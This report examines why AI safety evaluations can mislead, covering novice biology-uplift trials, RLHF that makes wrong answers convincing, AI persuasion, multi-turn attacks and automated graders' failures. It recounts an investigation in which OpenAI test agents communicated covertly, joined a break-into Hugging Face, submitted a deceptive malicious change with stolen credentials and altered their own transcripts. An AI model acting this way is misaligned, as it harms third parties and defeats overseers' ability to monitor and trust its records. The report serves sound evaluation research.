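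### Results at the laboratory bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether novices could do the work itself. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks, most of which stood in for stages of making a virus. They had 39 four-hour sessions and no human guidance. Half could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers turned off. The others could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The staff assessing the results did not know which group a sample came from.

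Hardly anyone in either group completed the core sequence of three tasks, which the researchers had registered in advance as the main outcome.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | *P*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.76 |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.06 |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.03 |

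The last row suggests a real benefit on one task, but it leaves out 25 people who missed too many sessions. Attendance may depend on how well the work is going, so the remaining groups may no longer have been alike. The result is also one of several comparisons, and each additional comparison makes it more likely that one will look significant by chance.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues looked for smaller signs of progress. The group with AI models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps they monitored. These results are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones and an early lead tends to carry through. The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they chose after the low completion rates had weakened the planned one. They estimated that access to AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as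 likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability of at least some benefit was about 85%.

The participants' records show some of what went wrong. On one task, the models often recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models placed their first orders sooner than those without, but those orders were correct about as often. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Of the participants with models, 40% never sent one a picture of their work. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong or incomplete answer, or know what to ask next.

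### Why the protocol and laboratory results differ

The low completion rate made the trial much less informative than its size suggests. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish. At the rate they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It would have needed roughly 440 people in each group, nearly six times as many as it had, for a 95% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. But it had well over a 95% chance of detecting the fivefold increase that Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example. Whether the trial was large enough therefore depends on how small an uplift would be dangerous.

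If the two studies measured the same thing, chance alone could explain the gap between their results, but only barely. If models had multiplied the odds of finishing the core sequence by 4.7, about 25% of the model group would have finished, or 19 people instead of four. That is 3.8 times the rate in the internet group, which is above the trial's 95% interval for this ratio, 0.24 to 2.62. But the lower end of the institute's interval, 2.8, corresponds to a ratio of about 2.5, which is just inside the trial's interval.

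But they measured different things, which probably matters more. A person can write a protocol at a desk with help from a model that writes well. Laboratory work also takes manual skill, the ability to recognise healthy cells and the patience to start again. Suppose that 20% of novices can produce a feasible plan with the internet and 54% with a model (an odds ratio of 4.7), and that one in ten people with a feasible plan can carry it out. Then 2% of the first group and 5.4% of the second would finish. In groups the size of Hong and colleagues', that is one or two people against four, a difference probably too small for the trial to detect. Models could therefore help a lot with planning without producing a visible difference in laboratory results.

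It is harder to tell whether the models differed. The laboratory participants started with models that were current in June 2025 and received newer ones in August, near the end of the study. The UK AI Security Institute reported on systems released up to October 2025 but does not say which ones were used in the protocol study.

The two groups of researchers also report different results on whether people who use a model more do better. The institute says that in its internal studies, novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and those who interacted with it more were more likely to succeed. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, heavier use did not predict success at growing cells. Neither finding is strong evidence about whether heavier use helps, because people chose how much to use the models. Determined people may ask more questions and also succeed more often, while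 people who are stuck may ask many questions and still fail.

### Models and users since mid-2025

Neither study shows how much the models of late 2026 would help. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial of novices using models released that year.

In the laboratory trial, a novice had to ask a question, understand the reply and act on it. Newer models may help by doing some of the work themselves. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* cites evidence that AI agents can now operate specialised biological software. A novice with such an agent would no longer need to know which tool to use or how to interpret its output, which removes some of the obstacles that held participants back. The agent still can't do the physical lab work, so it could help much more with design and planning than with experiments.

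Trials are slow and models are released quickly, so Vaccaro and colleagues propose forecasting uplift with a regression on a model's benchmark scores. They would run new trials only as spot checks or when the forecast is worrying. Such forecasts may not be accurate yet. Before the laboratory results came out, subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would complete the core sequence. They overestimated both rates and expected a large uplift, but the trial found no sign of one in that outcome.

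The trial could also understate the danger for reasons other than better models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because people are becoming more skilled at using AI. Their participants also had only eight weeks, and a real attacker could take longer. But in other ways the participants' work was easier than an attacker's, because an attacker would have to obtain the materials and equipment that the researchers supplied and join the separate tasks into one project. Neither study included trained biologists, who would spot a model's mistakes more easily and could carry out a plan that a novice could not.

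## Persuasive, long and numerous outputs

A trained biologist will catch mistakes that a novice misses, but only if they notice what needs checking and have time to check it. Persuasive wording can lead an expert to accept an error, a long answer can make the one sentence that matters easy to miss, and a single test can produce more text than a whole team could read.

### How training can make errors convincing

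Developers commonly train models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, and the developer trains a second model to predict those ratings, then trains the first model to give answers with high predicted ratings. If people sometimes approve wrong answers because they sound right, this process rewards answers for being convincing as well as correct.

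Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people judge answers from models before and after RLHF. The researchers already knew which answers were correct. In a reading task, 35 people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, saw a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In a programming task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and could run it on their own test cases.

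Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but evaluators approved more of their answers, including the wrong ones.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers approved, before → after training | All judgements that were mistaken, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings from the same kind of task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general ratings of chatbots | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
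| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The middle column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the rise. In the first row, evaluators judging the trained model did worse than if they had tossed a coin.

Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence, such as statistics, was easier to believe. Its wrong programs became harder to follow, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators therefore relied on a few simple tests, which the faulty programs often passed. They put in no less effort than before, spending an average of 558 seconds on each program from the trained model and 540 on each earlier one.

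When evaluators approve wrong programs more often, their approval is weaker evidence that a program is correct. Suppose half of the programs are wrong and evaluators approve 80% of the correct ones. At the rates in the last row, 27% of approved programs would be wrong before training and 37% after.

### How far the result reaches

The time limit probably caused many of the errors in the reading task. The average passage was about 5,000 *tokens*, the words and word fragments in which models process text. It would take about 16 minutes to read, at a typical three quarters of a word per token and 240 words a minute. Evaluators with three minutes had to search the passage for evidence or trust the model's account of it. The time limit is a weaker explanation for the programming result, because evaluators could run the program and on average stopped before their ten minutes were up.

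The programming experiment has a different weakness. The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train on, so they rewarded the model for passing each problem's two easiest tests. They chose this substitute because people checking programs tend to write simple tests, and it agreed with evaluators' verdicts about as well as evaluators agreed with each other. But because the training rewarded passing simple tests, it is less surprising that the model became good at passing them.

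Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding answers that were actually correct. These models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong. The problem therefore seems to come from rewarding answers for looking right, and better checking during training should reduce it. The experiments used small models from 2023 and did not vary the evaluators' skill or the time they had, so they can't show how often a domain expert with a whole afternoon would be misled by an error from a late-2026 model.

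The researchers asked whether answers were correct. Convincing errors can also make safety evaluators misjudge risk. Evaluators will overrate the risk if they believe wrong instructions for making a weapon, and underrate it if they believe a false assurance that an experiment is safe or approve a program with a security flaw.

Some later findings support parts of this account. In a large 2026 persuasion study, people mostly failed to notice a model's inaccurate claims, and that same year professional investigators took some time to notice errors in AI-written analysis. Neither case compares a model before and after training on human approval, so neither confirms that the training was the cause. Developers treat misleading answers as a current problem. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, for example, lists tests of whether its GPT-6.2 models conceal or misrepresent what stopped them from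 finishing a task.

### Out-persuading experts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four persuasion experiments with 6,923 listeners. In the first, listeners rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. The strongest human persuaders were 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They moved listeners 8.3 points further than a chat about an unrelated subject did, and the AI models moved listeners 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

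Many of the debaters then spent about eight hours studying and practising against the AI that had beaten them, but remained 4.1 points behind. In another experiment, a model was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to a charity.

Persuading a debate audience is different from misleading a safety evaluator. The listeners were giving opinions on policy, where changing your mind isn't necessarily a mistake, and nobody had asked them to look for faults. An evaluator expects faults, can reread an answer and look things up, and is often judging a matter of fact. The researchers had also instructed the models to persuade, whereas an evaluator usually reads text that a model wrote for another purpose. The 4.6 points therefore don't show how many dangerous outputs an evaluator would miss.

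The study's findings on accuracy are more relevant to evaluation. A persuader's share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Listeners felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Knowing the subject gave limited protection. The AI models beat the human persuaders by 7.0 points among listeners who knew relatively little about the issue and by 5.4 points among those who knew more.

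When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted listeners again five to ten months later, the AI models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is reassuring about a single political conversation, but less so for an evaluator who has to record a risk level the same day.

### Errors hidden by length

The AI models' advantage seems to have come from how much they wrote. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held a model to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The restriction changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. The restriction also cut the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Among the 13 groups in the first two experiments, those that made more claims were more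 persuasive.

A typical conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. At 37 claims per conversation, a listener gets a new one every 23 seconds, which is too fast to check any of them. Evaluators can take longer, but their time is also limited. Suppose an answer contains one dangerous error, and an evaluator has half an hour and needs three minutes to check each claim, so they can check ten. If the answer makes 12 claims and they choose which to check at random, they have an 83% chance of checking the one with the error. If it makes 37, an evaluator with the same knowledge has a 27% chance.

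Experts don't pick claims to check at random, and should do better by starting with those that look most doubtful. Convincing wording undermines this strategy because the error may be in the claim that looks least doubtful. AI critiques, which point out possible faults, are one attempt to help evaluators choose what to check.

Careful readers also miss things in long text, even when it is honest. The *Code Red!* researchers, for example, sometimes overlooked brief warnings in long answers. An evaluator could similarly miss a sentence that turns a harmless explanation into a usable instruction.

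### Danger spread over a conversation

A conversation can be dangerous even if an evaluator would be right to pass each answer on its own. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) sums up a safety evaluation in the question "Given a specific input, did the model do the right thing?" In a conversation, that input includes all the user's earlier messages and the model's earlier answers.

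Business Standard describes an example from the publication in which a user planning a romance scam claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, but together they suggest that the user intends to target vulnerable people. An evaluator who sees only one answer cannot detect this intention, however much they know about fraud.

In other conversations, the danger does appear in a single answer, but only after several messages. Anthropic warns that people obtain harmful information by escalating gradually, so a model that handles the first message well "may respond inappropriately by the fifth" (quoted by Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*). An evaluator could recognise the danger in that fifth answer without reading the earlier ones, but would never see it in a test that stops after one message.

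Anthropic recommends having an AI model play the user and react to each answer, then failing the whole conversation if any response is inappropriate. This should catch gradual escalation. It will catch the romance scam only if the evaluator judges each response in light of the earlier messages, because every response would pass on its own.

The rule also makes results depend on conversation length. If each response has an independent 2% chance of being inappropriate, 18% of ten-response conversations will fail and 45% of thirty-response ones, with no change in the model. Likewise, an evaluator who wrongly objects to 1% of harmless responses will fail 26% of harmless thirty-response conversations. Different developers' failure rates per conversation are therefore hard to compare unless they also report the length.

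Results from short and long tests can differ greatly. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that attacks on Google's Gemini 3 Pro succeeded about 18% of the time with a single message and 73% with several. In the same report, one of Amazon's models was less vulnerable in the longer test. The attacker also had several attempts and a chance to adapt in the longer test, so the increase for Gemini doesn't measure the effect of length alone.

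Reading whole conversations takes more time, and may still not be enough if someone splits a project across several conversations or accounts. OpenAI says it is still working to extend its alignment tests to longer interactions.

### More material than anyone can read

Models that work on their own can produce records far longer than a chat. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to exploit known software flaws. Some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what three investigators learned about the break-in during six days at OpenAI's offices. Two worked for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

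OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a system for installing software, where they posted over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents joined the attack.

The time the investigators would have needed to read everything on the board depends on how many minutes they would have spent on each item. The table assumes 70,000 items and three people each reading eight hours a day.

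| Assumed time per item | Total reading time | Working days for three people |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 583 hours | 24 |
| 1 minute | 1,167 hours | 49 |
| 5 minutes | 5,833 hours | 243 |

In six such days, they could have spent about seven seconds on each item. An average of one minute per item is probably too low, because about 6,000 of the items were files and many messages made sense only to someone who knew the surrounding discussion.

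The board was also the smaller part of the evidence. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents had done and reasoned, many of them several million tokens long. If the average was two million tokens, one transcript would take about 104 hours to read, under the earlier assumptions about words per token and reading speed. One person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 68 years to read them all.

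Investigators could read a random sample of 300 of the 70,000 messages to estimate how common a frequent behaviour was. If it appeared in 10% of messages, their estimate would usually be within three or four percentage points. But safety evaluators are often looking for something as rare as one message in 7,000. If only ten of the messages revealed something especially dangerous, the sample would miss all ten about 96% of the time.

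### How the investigators chose what to examine

The investigators first had to find the agents' messages among about 20 million entries in the relevant part of the software system. The agents began their messages with "zz", so the investigators could easily narrow the search to 1.2 million entries. Most of these were fragments of files. The investigators reassembled them into about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages, with a few thousand items still unclassified. They and an OpenAI researcher examined the other 18.8 million entries, and the investigators concluded that these did not look like deliberate communication.

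OpenAI chose the transcripts, and changed how it selected them during the investigation. It found the first set of about 285 by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face. Investigators can learn from such a set how the attack worked, but they can't easily tell what share of all the agents took part, because those that did are overrepresented. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts that it had found by searching for use of the message board. With this broader set, the investigators could also study agents that had used the board without joining the attack.

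To estimate how much was still missing, the investigators tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that wrote them. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but that they had only a little over 90% of it because the transcripts had gaps. A sample of 100 can't support a much stronger claim. Even if they had traced every message, by the rule of three up to 3% of messages could still have come from agents missing from their transcripts.

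### What they left to AI

METR says the investigators "had to heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, often with one agent managing many others, to look for patterns and pick out a small number of passages for people to inspect. OpenAI provided the computing credits for the work, worth about $400,000. Companies that monitor everyday use face a similar problem. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude scores its own conversations by priority for human review.

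The investigators delegated analysis to AI agents but still had a lot to read, because the agents wrote well over a thousand pages. This analysis was often hard to understand and often failed to highlight the most important findings. The investigators checked as much as they could by hand, but short passages from messages or transcripts were difficult to interpret without a lot of context. As a result, the investigators had to accept much of what the agents reported.

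Some of it was wrong. One AI agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR expects that other errors remain. It thinks a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of them, but that nobody could have done the work by hand in six days.

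A second limitation is that the AI agents described events in a biased way. In one case, an agent in the incident had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with an innocent-sounding description. The AI-written account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. Another AI agent, which the investigators asked to review the case, suggested that the first account may have made the behaviour sound too serious. The investigators worry that this bias has made their own impressions of the incident too charitable. They had the expertise to recognise the deception in this case, but they couldn't apply it to passages that the AI agents never showed them.

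The third limitation is that GPT-5.6 Sol was both a subject of the investigation and its main tool. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack were copies of it. The investigators did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they are not confident that they would have noticed.

The report's figures also depend on how the investigators worded their instructions to the AI agents. At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria and counted some other ways of interfering with the scoring. Readers could form very different ideas of how common the behaviour was, depending on which figure they saw.

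Some agents altered their transcripts to show one command while the computer ran another. The AI search found clear signs of this in 96 transcripts but missed several cases that the investigators knew about. Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious test, but they can't rule out subtler ones. Even an evaluator who had read every transcript would have needed other evidence to know whether each one was accurate.

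According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident, including how training had led to the behaviour, could take weeks or months. At the reading speeds above, three people could not read all the transcripts even with a few more months, but they could check far more of what the AI agents had told them.

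## Using AI models to grade outputs

METR's investigators delegated reading to AI because they had only six days. Developers who test a model with thousands of prompts also delegate reading to AI, but usually for the narrower task of scoring each output for harm. An AI model or classifier that scores outputs in place of a person is called an *automated grader*.

### From output to verdict

When a tester gets an answer to a request, such as one about hacking, the developer's software sends the answer to the grader, normally with the request. The software also sends either a policy that defines harmful content or a rubric, a list of criteria that domain experts have usually drafted. The grader returns a score, which may be a yes or no, a rating from 1 to 5, or a probability. The software records an answer as harmful if its score is above the developer's chosen threshold. People then read a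 sample of the answers and compare their verdicts with the grader's.

A lower threshold catches more harmful outputs but also flags more harmless ones, so researchers report two error rates. The *false-negative rate* is the share of harmful outputs that a grader passes, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless outputs that it flags. A grader with a false-negative rate of 12% catches 88% of harmful outputs, which is its recognition rate.

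People who check an AI grader by reading only the outputs it flagged can count its false alarms, but they will never see a dangerous output that it passed. Finding those is slow because nearly all passed outputs are harmless, so a small random sample will usually miss the dangerous ones.

### HarmBench's classifier

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a new set of harmful requests and a classifier that grades outputs better than a search for refusal phrases does. The team trained the classifier, a small open-weight model, on verdicts from GPT-4, then compared its verdicts with human labels on about 600 outputs. According to its documentation, *HarmBench Llama 2 13b cls*, the classifier agreed with the human labels 93.19% of the time, compared with 88.37% for GPT-4 using another team's instructions and 69.93% for the search for refusal phrases.

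Other researchers have since relied on that validation. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) used the classifier to score experiments in which AI models attacked other AI models, so its fitted line relating attack success to the capability gap depends on this one grader. The experiments allowed up to 25 attempts per request and counted a single flagged answer as a success. If a grader wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, 25 harmless answers have a 40% chance of producing at least one false success. The real chance is probably lower, because a grader that is right about one answer will tend to be right about similar ones.

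### When the outputs change

A grader that does well on one set of outputs may do much worse on another. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested HarmBench's classifier and three other open graders on 100 answers, half of them harmful according to a majority of three people. HarmBench's classifier judged 83% of the answers correctly, ten percentage points below its agreement rate in the original validation. The researchers then had an AI model rewrite the answers as bullet points, news reports or stories while keeping the meaning. People who labeled the rewritten answers without seeing the original labels agreed with those labels almost perfectly. The table shows each grader's false-negative rate.

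| Grader | Original answers | Bullet points | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's classifier | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |

These rates are rough because they come from only 50 harmful answers. HarmBench's classifier missed six of the original answers, so its true miss rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 24%. But it missed 18 of the same 50 answers once they read like stories, and luck is unlikely to explain that increase.

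Eiras and colleagues also altered outputs to mislead the graders. WildGuard, the most accurate of the four graders on the original outputs, classified every altered harmful output as safe, while HarmBench's classifier was misled least. Accuracy on ordinary outputs was therefore a poor guide to which grader would withstand an attack.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a larger test. Researchers in Munich and Montreal used five attack methods to put 100 HarmBench requests to four open-weight models, and collected human labels for 6,642 answers. They selected equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, so that guessing would be right half the time. On average, HarmBench's classifier and three other graders did only slightly better than guessing. Accuracy varied with the topic, the attack and the model attacked. When the researchers asked for harmful content directly, HarmBench's classifier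 correctly graded 45% of one model's answers and 58% of another's.

Moving the threshold didn't solve the problem. For answers from one model, the researchers calculated how often a grader called JailJudge scored a randomly chosen harmful answer higher than a harmless one. Depending on the attack, it did so 48% to 64% of the time, compared with 50% for random scores.

These results describe hard cases. To save effort, the researchers labelled only answers that another grader, a version of the one Souly and colleagues built, had already flagged. This excluded most plain refusals, which are easy to grade, and any dangerous answers that grader had missed. A grader could do badly on this set and still judge most of a model's outputs correctly. The researchers also labelled partial compliance as harmful, even if the content was wrong. Some graders may apply a stricter definition, in which case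 part of the disagreement is about what "harmful" means.

The flagged answers also allow a check on the first grader. People considered 1,437 of them harmful and 5,205 harmless, so nearly four in five flags were false alarms. (The paper prints the percentages the other way round, but it also says that the mildest ratings were the most common, which fits the counts.) False alarms at this rate can reverse a comparison between attacks. The researchers correct for them with

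corrected success rate = reported success rate × share of flags that people confirm

If an attack has a reported success rate of 80% and people confirm a quarter of the answers the grader flagged, its corrected rate is 20%. An attack with a reported rate of 50% and 60% of its flagged answers confirmed has a higher corrected rate, 30%. In one of the paper's comparisons, the attack with the highest reported rate had the lowest corrected one. That attack makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, and the grader can raise a false alarm on each one. The correction removes false alarms but can't add back dangerous answers that the grader missed.

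### Checking a grader against fallible people

Researchers validate graders against human labels, but people make mistakes too, especially about technical outputs. Suppose that people who label outputs as dangerous or safe are right 80% of the time, a grader is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (0.80 × 0.95) + (0.20 × 0.05) = 0.77

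The grader appears to be only 77% accurate, although it is right far more often than the people whose labels serve as the standard.

| Grader | Truly right | Agrees with the human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Makes independent errors | 95% | 77% |
| Makes no errors | 100% | 80% |
| Copies every human label | 80% | 100% |

A developer who chose the grader with the highest agreement would pick the least accurate of the three. Training on human labels can produce a grader like that.

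If a developer knows how accurate the labels are, and the errors are independent, the calculation also works backwards:

grader's accuracy = (agreement + label accuracy − 1) / (2 × label accuracy − 1)

Agreement with human labels isn't enough to determine a classifier's accuracy, because the labels may be wrong. For example, HarmBench's classifier agreed with 93.19% of the human labels used to validate it. If 95% of those labels were correct and the classifier's mistakes were independent of the labelers', its accuracy would be about 98%. But if it had made all the same mistakes as the labelers and some of its own, its accuracy would be only 88%.

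Researchers often publish too little information for readers to judge how reliable the human labels are. Tallam, in the Hindustan Times, cites an analysis of 284 papers on evaluating long texts. More than half of the papers did not report whether the human reviewers agreed with one another.

### When the grader and the model make the same mistakes

A grader's mistakes are most harmful when the model being tested makes the same ones. If a model wrongly tells a user that an experiment is safe, and the grader has learned the same falsehood, the grader will pass the answer.

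Two accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are right, so a measure of how often their errors coincide has to allow for accuracy. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure with the same form as Cohen's kappa, in which chance agreement is how often two models of the given accuracies would agree if their errors were unrelated. For example, if two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, then by chance both would be right on 64% of the questions and would choose the same wrong option on another 1.3% (0.2 × 0.2 / 3), a total of 65.3%. If they actually agree on 75%, their similarity is (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) = 0.28, where 0 would mean unrelated errors. The full measure uses the probability that each model assigns to every option, so two models that both assign a high probability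 to an answer count as more alike than two that barely favour it.

Goel and colleagues had nine models grade, without an answer key, the answers of 39 models to more than 8,700 questions. The models had also answered the questions in multiple-choice form, which provided a separate measure of accuracy and similarity. Graders gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own. After allowing for accuracy, the correlation between score and similarity was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the grader. For example, one of the larger Qwen models marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice questions (51% against 41%).

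Goel and colleagues found that among 130 models, more accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. This is a problem for relying on AI graders once outputs become too difficult for people to assess. However, the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, and the researchers caution that their findings are correlations and don't show that similarity causes the higher scores.

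*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two of the 71 models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. It also found that AI graders underrate models more accurate than themselves, because a grader marks a correct answer wrong if it would have answered differently. In a test for dangerous capabilities, a grader could similarly dismiss a more capable model's working method as nonsense.

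### Why a panel of graders adds less than it seems to

Using several graders seems an obvious remedy, but it runs into the same difficulty as a panel of people with a shared misconception. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten graders choose the better of two answers in pairs where the researchers already had a trusted label. The ten consisted of five small open-weight models, each with two kinds of instruction. The average correlation between two graders' errors was 0.206. Correcting for this with the design effect, as for hours of red teaming, gives the equivalent number of independent graders:

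10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) ≈ 3.5

The correlation was higher among leading models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies and were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. By the same formula, the three are equivalent to about 1.4 independent graders. On a second dataset, made for safety research, they were right only 71% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 68% of the time.

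Adding five small open-weight models to a panel of six leading ones doubled the panel's independent information on the first dataset, from the equivalent of 1.9 graders to 3.8. However, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone, so adding variety helps only if the extra graders are accurate enough.

Agreement among AI graders is also weak evidence that they are right about harm. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the graders agreed almost completely with each other on some kinds of request but consistently contradicted the human labels.

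### How a suggested label affects people

Developers often have people review an AI grader's verdicts. Tallam warned against this using a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers, reported in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025). In the main part, the workers read 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccines in New York and chose which of 20 themes applied to each. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some groups worked unaided, while others saw labels suggested by an AI model.

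When workers labeled without seeing GPT-4's suggestions, their majority choice matched 40% of the suggested labels. When they could see the suggestions, it matched 81% to 87%, depending on how the researchers displayed them. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI did not remove the effect. Workers were no faster with suggestions than without.

The effect matters for validation because developers may use the reviewed labels to test the same model. The same GPT-4 labels had an F1 score of 0.47 when compared with labels from people working unaided, and 0.79 when compared with labels from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and wrongly applied labels.

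The workers may have been right to accept some suggestions, since the themes were open to interpretation and had no answer key. Schroeder and colleagues also point out that experts may resist suggestions better than crowdworkers. For risk judgements, a developer can avoid the problem by having evaluators record a verdict before they see the grader's. The same precaution would make sense before they read an AI critique.

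Labels can also sway AI graders. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) tested five models by having them compare pairs of summaries that the same AI model had written. The researchers labelled one summary in each pair as the work of a language model and the other as that of an older method. The labels shifted between 29% and 51% of the models' decisions towards the option the label favoured. Those labels concerned authorship, but seeing an earlier verdict of "safe" might similarly bias a grader towards the same verdict, so a second grader should also work without the first one's result.

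### Partial remedies

An expert-written rubric can supply knowledge that a grader lacks, though it covers only what its writers thought of. With a rubric, a grader can check whether a protocol includes a particular step, which is easier than judging whether the protocol is dangerous. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested several graders on 5,003 rubric judgements from seven benchmarks. On yes-or-no criteria for chatbots' replies about health, the graders matched the majority of human raters 70% to 80% of the time. On criteria with several levels, the graders agreed with one another more than with the human labels in all seven datasets. None of the tasks involved dangerous capabilities.

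Testing a grader on items with known outcomes avoids the circularity, because it compares the grades with facts instead of opinions. Running a program can show whether it exploits a flaw, and the UK AI Security Institute had laboratory results for some of the virology protocols it scored. Few such outcomes are available for the most serious harms.

A developer can also send disputed cases to domain experts. This uses their time well, but it fails when graders make the same mistake and no dispute arises. Imagine two graders that each miss 20% of dangerous outputs. If their errors are independent, both will miss 4%, and the experts will see all the other dangerous outputs that either grader missed. If the errors have a correlation of 0.56, as with the three leading models, both graders will miss

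0.2² + 0.56 × 0.2 × 0.8 ≈ 13%

Experts who examined only the disputes would never see these outputs, so they also need a random sample of those that both graders passed.

Sending uncertain cases to another AI model is cheaper but has the same weakness. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this with Jev, a fast classifier that reports its confidence. When Jev was most confident but wrong, the other graders gave the same verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Sending Jev's less confident verdicts to a second grader improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single grader, even with ideal confidence thresholds.

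Developers can measure a grader's error rates while it is in use by planting test items whose correct labels they already know. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure each grader's accuracy and the mistakes that graders share. Kim and colleagues advise measuring each grader separately for every model it grades. The planted items also have to resemble the real outputs in style and difficulty. In *Know Thy Judge*, HarmBench's classifier would have looked acceptable if tested only on the original answers, but it missed a third of the stories.

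Planted items can also be used to check human reviewers, but easy ones reveal little. Schroeder and colleagues gave each worker two, chosen because nearly everyone had agreed on them beforehand. Workers failed about 12% of them, with no significant difference between those who saw suggestions and those who didn't. The results showed that workers were paying attention, but not how strongly the suggestions influenced them.

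### What the savings buy

Automated graders are popular largely because they are cheap. Jev made all 5,003 judgements in 29 seconds for about six cents. The most expensive of the standard graders in the main comparison cost about $20, and the slowest took 1 hour 45 minutes. A person who spent one minute on each judgement would need 83 hours. At these prices, a developer can grade every output and repeat the test after each change to the model. Fatigue doesn't affect automated graders, and using them spares people from reading large amounts of violent or abusive material.

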